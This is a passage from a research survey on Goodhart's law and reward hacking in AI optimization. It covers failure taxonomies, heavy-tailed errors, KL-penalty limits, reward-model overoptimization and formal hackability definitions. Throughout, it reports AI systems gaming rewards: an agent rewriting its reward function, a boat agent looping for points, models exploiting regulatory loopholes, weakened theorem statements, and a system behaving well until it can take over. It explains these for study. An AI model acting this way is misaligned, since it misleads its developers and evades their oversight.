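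Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this. In the first, the rule people learned was always an approximation, like a straight line through a short piece of a curve, and its errors grow as values move farther out. In the second, the rule was correct where people tested it, but conditions change beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the damage at its top readings is worse than the earlier pattern would predict. The content recommender in the previous section passed such a boundary when its spare resources ran out.

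Garrabrant also gives a geometric example, in which redness and ripeness are plotted on two axes. The two are correlated, and no possible tomato lies outside a large circle around the average. A modest search for the reddest tomato finds one that is high on both, but a large enough search ends near the reddest point on the circle, where ripeness is only average. At that point, the limits on possible tomatoes determine the result, and the correlation no longer matters.

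*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) cites a machine learning example, a boat racing game whose designers wanted the agent to follow the track. The agent earned more reward by going in circles and repeatedly hitting the same reward blocks. The reward was a reasonable guide as long as boats raced, but the agent found situations where it could earn reward without racing.

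In an extremal failure, the target usually improves at first and then gets worse as the search continues. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average true reward starts at 0.31, climbs to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls toward 0.10 as the program increasingly selects a rare, poor output that the proxy overrates. With a second proxy, whose largest error is on an output that was already common, the true reward falls from the start. An immediate fall suggests that the metric was already bad in the ordinary range, while an extremal failure may not be visible until the search is strong.

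*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall when people use a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, to choose the best of many answers. Gao and colleagues also saw it in their experiments. They inferred that normally distributed noise alone could not explain the fall, because with only that noise, the true score would always increase with the proxy score, as it does in the table above. They think extremal failure is mainly responsible, though *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are less rare than under a bell curve, can also make the highest scores misleading.

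### Causal: changing the proxy leaves the target alone

Ripening turns a tomato red, so redness can serve as a proxy for the target, ripeness. Dyeing the tomato makes it redder without making it riper. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Ethylene gas doesn't cause this failure, because it ripens the fruit.

A person can break the link between the target and the metric at several points. In the packing house, ripeness produces pigment, and pigment produces the sensor reading. Someone can substitute dye for the pigment, or a clerk can set the metric directly by changing the figure in the evening report. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe acting on a cause that the metric and the target share. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two different tests. This need not be harmful, but the scores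 on one test will probably predict scores on the other less well than before.

When Garrabrant wrote his post, he couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal type, because most AI systems didn't act on their surroundings in a way that would make it a problem. Krakovna and Kumar give an example from Rocks & Diamonds, a simulated environment where an agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area. If the agent can change the reward function to reward rocks, it can increase its reward without delivering more diamonds. They classify this tampering as causal. Such tampering is a more practical concern now that agents edit files and run programs.

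A causal failure can occur when someone changes the proxy rather than only using it to choose. Redness is still a good guide if the manager leaves the tomatoes alone and picks the reddest, but not if the crew makes some of them redder. A developer who only compares finished algorithms on test questions can't cause this failure, because choosing an algorithm doesn't affect how well it performs.

### Adversarial: another party exploits the metric

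Suppose growers learn that the sensor scans only the top of each tomato. They pack unripe fruit with its reddest side up and sell it to the packing house. The growers want to sell their fruit whether or not it is ripe, and they can use any weakness in the metric to do it. Krakovna and Kumar point out that an adversary can exploit all three of the other failures.

"Causal" describes how the link between proxy and target breaks, and "adversarial" describes who breaks it and why, so a failure can be both. A manager who believed that dye ripens tomatoes would be making a purely causal mistake, and would stop using dye after tasting a dyed tomato. The crew that dyed 400 tomatoes for a bonus broke the link in the same way, but it has a reason to hide the dye and to look for another trick if the manager bans it.

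Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for failures like the crew's, where the incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The other party doesn't have to tamper with anything. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, it arranges for what it wants to occur where the metric reads too high, so selecting for high scores also selects what it wants. For example, a grower with unripe fruit to sell could send it to be scanned at sunset, when everything looks redder. This method can have no correlation with the grower's goal across all possible cases and still work well among those that pass.

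An adversarial failure requires the other party to know or discover what the metric rewards. If the manager secretly changes the sensor, the growers' trick stops working until they learn about the change, but overripe fruit is still just as overripe. Garrabrant suggests secrecy as a defense against people but doubts it would work against a superintelligent system. Waiting for evidence may not help either, because a capable adversary can behave well until testing ends.

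The entrants who searched for loopholes in an AI safety challenge's metric were adversaries in this sense. It is harder to decide whether a model can be one. In 2022, Gao and colleagues left out the adversarial category because they thought their models were too weak for it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies models that, after training, exploit gaps in real-world regulations without being told to, because doing so raises their reward.

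A model that exploits a loophole in a regulator's rules looks adversarial to the regulator. It is less clear that the model is adversarial to its developer, since it may be pursuing exactly the reward the developer set. Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart requires the model to have a different goal. His example is a system that does what people want until it has the power to take over, and then pursues its own goal. A developer can't tell from one exploited loophole whether a model is pursuing the reward it was given or a different goal.

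### A hard case: longer answers

Chatbots trained on human preferences tend to write longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this to the training data, in which people choose the longer answer disproportionately often. Reward models therefore learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Models that grade other models show a similar pattern. In one set of medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. In six-turn conversations, the gain was 3 places.

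Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both causal and extremal failure. The failure is causal if informative answers just happen to be long, so that padding an answer adds words without adding information. It is extremal if adding length improves answers within the range covered by the reward model's training data, but stops improving them when they get much longer.

If someone lengthens a moderately short answer, it should gain nothing on the first account and something on the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* provides some evidence for the second. It reports that two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favored the longer response. So length is at least sometimes a sign of content that people want.

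The effect of answer length is difficult to test directly. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the better one 99.3% of the time, so the effects of length and quality were nearly impossible to separate. The researchers then generated versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones and asked the same people to judge again. This still doesn't isolate length, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and writing to a word count may change the quality in other ways.

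Causal and extremal failures probably both occur, perhaps in the same model. The labels fit a particular change better than they fit a proxy as a whole. For example, repeating a paragraph is a causal failure however long the answer is, while adding a tenth relevant example to an answer that needed three is closer to an extremal failure.

### Are there only four?

Garrabrant wrote that there are "(at least) four" mechanisms. Critics have argued that one of them doesn't belong and that the list may be incomplete.

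*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, even among the very tall, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but selecting on it doesn't make it a worse one. The objection is strong because Manheim and Garrabrant themselves define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship. In the worked example, expected ripeness is half the reading at every level, so the relationship doesn't collapse. The mistake is to treat the winning score as the true value. This is common enough in machine learning to justify keeping the category, but it is much milder than the other three failures.

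Agents that seize control of their own reward signal may exhibit a fifth mechanism. Demski and Garrabrant say this behavior could be extremal, because it is far from typical, or causal, because it breaks the link between reward and value. They also allow that it could be "a fifth, or something all its own".

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes that the adversarial category describes agents while the others describe statistics or causes, which makes it hard to prove that the categories cover everything or don't overlap. In a reply to the post, Manheim says that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" describes a reason the other failures happen, not a separate mechanism.

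Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* starts from a causal diagram of the action, the target and the measurement. Someone can be wrong about which things affect which (structure), the form of an effect (function), or the chance variation (randomness). The scheme is meant to be complete because the diagram has no other parts. These errors correspond roughly to causal, extremal and regressional failures, respectively.

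The drawback of Mateusz's account is that it treats every failure as a mistaken belief. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that a causal failure can happen without one. Their example is a planner who uses a good model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Mateusz would say that the planner's diagram was wrong because it left out the effect of the windmills. They disagree largely about whether a model of the wind should include the planner. The four-part scheme is more practical for somebody investigating a suspicious score, despite its overlaps, because it prompts them to ask whether anyone stood to gain.

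### Where overfitting belongs

A model overfits when it does well on the examples used for fitting or selection and worse on new ones of the same kind. Gao and colleagues describe this as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample. Sources differ on which mechanism is responsible. Garrabrant lists many cases of overfitting as extremal, but he also presents a held-out test set, the standard check for overfitting, as a way to correct regressional error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) groups overfitting in model selection with the optimizer's curse and attributes it to random variation in the selection score.

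Ordinary overfitting fits better under regressional failure than extremal failure. The new examples fall in the same range as the old ones, and the model's excess score on the old ones comes from chance in how they were sampled. Manheim and Garrabrant instead link extremal failure to underfitting, where a model is too simple for the relationship it is supposed to capture.

This can also explain why performance on new examples sometimes falls as training continues, even though the target never falls in the tomato table. The table assumes equally large errors for every tomato, but a complex model can match chance patterns in a sample more closely than a simple one, so more of its score may be luck. *Decision System Engineering* shows that when candidates come from two groups, a single passing score admits too many from the group with noisier scores, and worse ones. Further training can therefore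 favor models that are luckier and less able, even without extrapolation.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which a model predicts historical data very accurately but is biased for one treatment that hardly anyone received. A program that searches for the decision with the best predicted outcome can choose that treatment because of the bias. This isn't quite extrapolation, because the treatment does appear in the data, but the error is systematic and a fresh sample won't average it away. Held-out examples from the same history usually expose ordinary overfitting, but they could easily miss this error because they would also contain almost no cases of the treatment.

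## When more optimization stops helping and when it does harm

Suppose the packing-house manager picks tomatoes by redness alone, narrowing the choice from the reddest tenth of the batch to the reddest hundredth, then to the single reddest tomato. As the choice gets stricter, the average ripeness of the chosen fruit can keep rising, level off or fall. The result depends mostly on how large the sensor's errors can get and whether the largest errors occur on bad fruit. Two sensors that look equally accurate on an ordinary batch can differ greatly in how ripe their highest-scoring tomatoes are.

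### Strong, weak and benign

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric as M = G + Z, where G is the target and Z is an error. They keep only the items in the top fraction α of scores and compute the correlation between M and G among them. If the correlation approaches zero as α shrinks, they call Goodhart's law weak, because raising the score further is useless. If it turns negative, they call the law strong, because doing so is harmful.

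This correlation shows whether the metric can still rank the top-scoring candidates, but they may all be good even when it is low. In the earlier tomato example with normal noise, the correlation is 0.71 across the whole batch and only about 0.25 within the reddest thousandth. Yet the tomatoes in that thousandth are on average 2.4 standard deviations riper than the batch, and selecting a smaller fraction by redness would yield even riper tomatoes on average.

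Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore also track the average target among high scorers. They distinguish four outcomes as the required score rises:

- No Goodhart effect: the correlation stays positive and the target approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the target still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average target stays below some level short of its maximum.
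- Strong: the average target falls to its minimum.

The same case can therefore have different names in the two papers.

| Case | What happens to the target | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal target, normal error | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Target with an upper limit, exponential error | Levels off below the limit | Weak | Weak |
| Target with an upper limit, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
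| Larger errors on worse items, in some cases | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

The 2025 names are more useful to someone deciding whether to continue, because they describe what happens to the target, though only in the limit. In the third row, a manager who stops at the right moment does much better than one who never selects, but the name "weak" doesn't convey this gain or its later loss.

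### Why the largest errors decide

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. Huge values are uncommon in a distribution with a heavy tail and almost never occur in one with a thin tail.

A simple case shows why this matters. Half the tomatoes are ripe (G = 1) and half are unripe (G = 0). The sensor adds an error that has nothing to do with ripeness. A reading of m then requires an error of m − 1 on a ripe tomato or an error of m on an unripe one. If p(x) is the density of errors of size x, the odds that a tomato with reading m is ripe are

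$$\frac{p(m-1)}{p(m)}$$

The table gives the resulting chance of ripeness for three kinds of error. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and thicker tails than the bell curve. Student's t, here with 3 degrees of freedom, looks like a bell curve near the middle but has heavy tails.

| Reading | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
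| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last, so a very high reading is much more likely if the tomato is ripe. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, e ≈ 2.72, so a reading of 100 is no better evidence of ripeness than a reading of 2. With the heavy tail, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so such a high reading is almost no evidence of ripeness, and the manager would do about as well picking at random.

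Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for targets with an upper limit and errors independent of the target. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of p falls far out in the tail. As the reading rises, the expected target approaches

$$\frac{E[G\,e^{\lambda G}]}{E[e^{\lambda G}]}$$

For normal errors, λ is infinite and the limit is the best possible target, while for heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero and the limit is the plain average. The Laplace errors in the table have λ = 1, so the limit is e/(1 + e), or 73%.

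The effect of optimization also depends on the target's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a target and an independent error that both follow power laws, meaning that the density falls as a power of the size. If the target has the heavier tail, the correlation between metric and target among top scorers approaches 1, because the highest scores come from items that are exceptional on the target. If the error has the heavier tail, that correlation turns negative.

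The negative correlation may seem strange when the error is independent of the target. But a worse item needs a larger error to reach a high score, and under a power law, an error that has to be large is usually much larger than it has to be. For an error density that falls as x^(−β), the average score of the items with target g that exceed m is

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

With β = 4 and m = 10, the unripe tomatoes that pass have an average score of 15, and the ripe ones that pass average 14.5. A manager who ranks them by score will tend to put the unripe ones first.

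El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content and adjusts it to the user's feedback. The user gradually comes to like whatever the program has shown. The metric was the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, calculated with an underestimate of this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the metric and the true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest metric had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any setting was 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows that choosing the setting with the highest metric can give a poor result even when the metric correlates strongly with the target.

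### When bad items get bigger errors

Errors that don't depend on the item do limited damage. In every column of the table, even the worst choice of reading above 1 leaves the manager no worse off than picking at random. But real errors often depend on the item. For example, a color sensor may make larger errors on bruised tomatoes than on sound ones.

Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can reverse the result if they depend on an item's true quality. If the errors vary most on the worst items, the highest scores eventually come from those items, and picking the top scorer becomes worse than picking at random. In one simulation, errors of this kind made the target fall even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

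Strong optimization can fail even when a metric's errors don't favor bad items on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a metric that is exact for very good and very bad items and noisy for those in between, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores go to mediocre items, so strong optimization brings the target back to average.

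Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases without assuming independence. In one, the target and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average target among items that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They conclude that the outcome stays benign, provided that the target varies more than the error. If the error varies more, optimization can do harm. For example, if the target has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so higher scores go with a worse target.

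In their other case, the target averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the target is low. Among items that score above a threshold m on the metric, the average target shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. At m = 10, it is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. A thinner tail therefore lowers the average target more, which is the opposite of what happens when the error is independent of the target. A developer needs to know which items have large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

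### Large rewards from a small change

Developers often try to limit the harm from an imperfect reward by keeping the trained model close to the original. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the new one gives it with probability P(x), then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

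The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows as the new model favors answers that the original rarely gave. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If a model used to choose evenly between two answers and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. During training, developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward as a penalty.

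Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model produces an answer with a reward of about 1,000 once in a million tries. A new model that gives such answers once in a thousand tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 1 while diverging from the original by only 0.006 nats. The same gain takes even less divergence when the answers are rarer and their rewards larger. If answers worth a million occur once in a trillion tries, giving them once in a million tries also raises the average by about 1, with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats.

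If the reward distribution has a thin tail, a model can't raise its average reward with negligible KL divergence by occasionally giving extreme answers, because those answers are too rare. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), giving answers worth 1,000 once in a thousand tries requires about 1 nat of KL divergence, and aiming for even higher rewards doesn't reduce that amount.

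In the heavy-tailed case, the new model behaves exactly like the original at least 99.9% of the time, so the target hardly improves while the reward rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof doesn't assume that the error is independent of the target, but their more reassuring theorem does. If the two are independent and both have thin tails, and the target has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough raises the target to any desired level.

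The first result proves that such a model exists, but training might never produce it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly thin ones. When they searched for text with unusually high reward, using the best they found 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of less than 0.03. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but a cap can distort the target. For instance, capped rewards would give a stock-trading program no incentive to avoid huge losses.

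### An experiment with a stand-in for people

The most influential experiment on this question dates from 2022. Gao and colleagues wanted to trace how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger, but it would have taken too many human judgments. They used a model in place of the people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, for 100,000 pairs.
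2. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimized answers against a proxy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the proxy's score.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had no part in the optimization.

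Best-of-n has a convenient formula for KL divergence. Let u be an answer's rank among everything the original model might write, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. The best of n answers has rank u with density nu^(n−1). Putting that into the definition gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as an upper bound, since answers can tie. With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

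$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The first term describes the gain and the second the growing damage. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a score of a²/(4b), and returns to zero at d = a/b. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
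| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten samples give 72% of the gain available at the peak. A developer loses little by stopping at 100 samples or by overshooting the peak by a factor of 40. Only an extremely large search would eliminate the gain. The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped at 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for the rest of that range.

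For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a different curve, d(a − b log d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same gains and the same damage, so a divergence that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for another. Adding a KL penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping it early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

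Larger proxies did less damage at a given divergence. Proxies with more training data generally did better too, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't move the peak much, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a more capable model doesn't automatically exploit a proxy sooner. But the experiments used only two sizes of language model, and neither could deliberately manipulate a grader.

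The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Exploiting a flaw that it shares with the proxy would raise both scores, so the experiment can't detect such flaws. The curves are therefore good evidence about what happens when one model imitates another, but less direct evidence about human preferences.

### What later experiments changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the amount of preference data limits the gain, which the earlier work had left unclear. In a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain can't exceed

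$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pC)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence, C is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. More comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly. Doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

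In the experiments, the highest gain rose in line with the square root of log C, even after noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log C fitted almost as well, but tests on the larger proxies favored the square root. The practical rule for developers is to let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data. The bound levels off but never falls. The gain falls because the proxy keeps scoring some outputs above others after its information about the target has run out.

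Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human judgments slows the damage, but each round helps less than the one before.

Nobody has settled why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiment, given that the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested had thin tails. They suspect that a reward model's errors are not independent of an answer's quality, since answers with large errors may have features that the proxy scores highly and people dislike. Alternatively, the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones Kwa and colleagues tested.

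Gui and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often best-of-n does harm with recent models. They write the expected target after picking the best of N answers as

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Here Q(u) is the average target among answers with rank u. At N = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark of average accuracy and still fail on the top-ranked answers, which matter most for selection. The formula also implies that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, so a developer who has correct answers for a sample of questions can check for such a fall directly.

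Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, on a public collection with 32 answers per question, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per math problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when it was given both the question and the answer. One declined when it was given only the answer. Its accuracy peaked when it chose the best of 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256.

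These results are encouraging for the small searches that many products use, but they don't show that a larger search would be safe. In the simulations, a very mildly heavy-tailed error looked harmless up to 512 samples, even though in theory the target must eventually fall. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee that the curve keeps rising beyond the size of that set.

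### A geometric account and a rule for stopping

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall without relying on noise. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point, and all possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far the policy lies in the arrow's direction.

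A walk across a fenced field works the same way. The target is how far east a walker gets, and the metric adds the distance east to the distance north. To raise the metric as fast as possible, the walker heads northeast, which also raises the target. After 2 meters east and 2 meters north, a fence blocks the way. The result now depends on the direction of the fence:

- If it leans to the east as it goes north, following it raises both the metric and the target.
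- If it runs due north, the metric rises and the target stays at 2.
- If it goes 1 meter west for every 2 meters north, the metric rises by 1 while the target falls by 1. After 4 more meters north, the metric is 6 and the target is back to 0.

The walker ran out of ways to improve the metric that also improved the target, even though the metric never changed and no error grew. A real training run meets many such boundaries, and each one can turn it in a harmful direction. A harmful turn is less likely when the angle between the arrows for the proxy and the target is smaller.

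If somebody knows that the angle is at most θ, they can stop before the target falls. Training should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below

$$\sin(\theta)\times\text{(length of the proxy's arrow)}$$

In the field, θ is 45 degrees and the arrow has length √2, so the threshold is 1. Open ground gives 1.41 per meter, so the walker continues. The harmful fence gives 0.45, so the walker stops with the target at 2. The fence that leans east gives 1.34 if it goes 1 meter east for every 2 meters north, so the walker can safely follow it.

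The rule is conservative because it must avoid harming any target within the angle. North is also 45 degrees from northeast, so if the real target had been the distance north, the walker would have stopped at 2 meters and missed the 4 meters along the fence.

In experiments on small simulated worlds, Karwowski and colleagues found that the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. Losing that much reward makes sense when a fall would be dangerous, but a developer who just wants a better chatbot will probably prefer to test the target periodically and stop optimizing when it drops.

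The 19.3% figure comes from randomly generated rewards in toy worlds and includes very small drops, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The rule also needs a reliable upper bound on the angle, because it no longer protects against harm if the true angle exceeds that bound. Setting the bound too high stops training earlier than necessary.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that every trained model differs from what its developers intended, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is the plausible default under heavy optimization. They therefore call for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI.

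Maier and colleagues are right that a rising curve doesn't guarantee further gains. Every method for predicting the peak relies on an assumption, such as a known angle or a curve that keeps its shape. But the evidence doesn't establish their claim that collapse is the default. The target fell in about a fifth of the simulated worlds and in few of the recent best-of-n tests. Those tests applied limited optimization pressure, however, and Maier and colleagues are concerned with far more capable systems. The evidence does support watching the target as pressure grows.

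### A metric that nearly equals the target

Strong optimization can do harm even when a metric is close to the target on average. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99 between metric and target, choosing fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Grading errors do more harm on hard problems, where few attempts are correct. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If one attempt in a million is correct, about 99.9% of the proofs that pass will be wrong. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the same share of passing proofs will still be wrong.

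A computer proof checker avoids this because it checks that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules, rather than estimating whether the proof looks convincing. In a system such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks them. If the rules are consistent and the kernel works correctly, no false statement can pass, even if a search makes billions of attempts by any method.

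Two results from the autumn of 2026 show that heavy optimization against a formal proof checker can still produce real mathematics. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem in mathematical optimization, also passed Lean, according to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

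The proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from the natural number 3 gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A theorem whose conditions contradict each other applies to nothing, but its proof passes easily. For a famous conjecture, mathematicians can guard against this by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The risk is greater when a model writes both the statement and the proof, because weakening the statement is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted.

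The same gap appears when developers use proofs to check software. Suppose they want a program that sorts a list, and they ask for proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the proof is correct. They also needed to require that the output contain everything in the original list.

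## Reward hacking: what it is and how often models do it

Reward hacking is scoring highly by a route that doesn't achieve the target. A model that submitted the empty-list program to earn a reward would be doing this. The definition works well enough for clear cases, but a developer can't use it to determine in advance whether a particular reward can be hacked, or to classify a model that reaches a high score by a strange but harmless route. More exact definitions help with both questions, though they classify some cases differently.

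### When a reward is open to hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

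A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a search that raises the proxy at every step can't lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms, so omitting it can never reverse a ranking.

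That holds only if the robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so at random half the time, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher even though its true reward is lower, so the rewards are hackable after all.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same amount. In the simplest version of the argument, the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies but disagree about a third. The third policy is 30% of the way from worst to best by the proxy and 60% of the way by the true reward. A fourth policy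 tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability 45% and the worst one otherwise. It is 45% of the way from worst to best by both rewards, so it beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward.

The same result holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random.

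When only a finite number of policies are available, as when a developer chooses among 27 finished versions of a model, Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy does exist. Their proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until some ranking reverses. Just before the reversal, two policies must tie, and the reward at that point ignores the difference between them without reversing any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. If each policy is a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. If they did, any reward would rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so a proxy could not ignore one distinction and keep the others.

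This is only partly reassuring, because the proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward. A developer who can't write down the true reward can't use the proof to choose a proxy.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on dishes and well on what people want. That possibility is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on it. A reward is therefore "hackable" if hacking is possible, however unlikely.

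### A definition that starts from ordinary behavior

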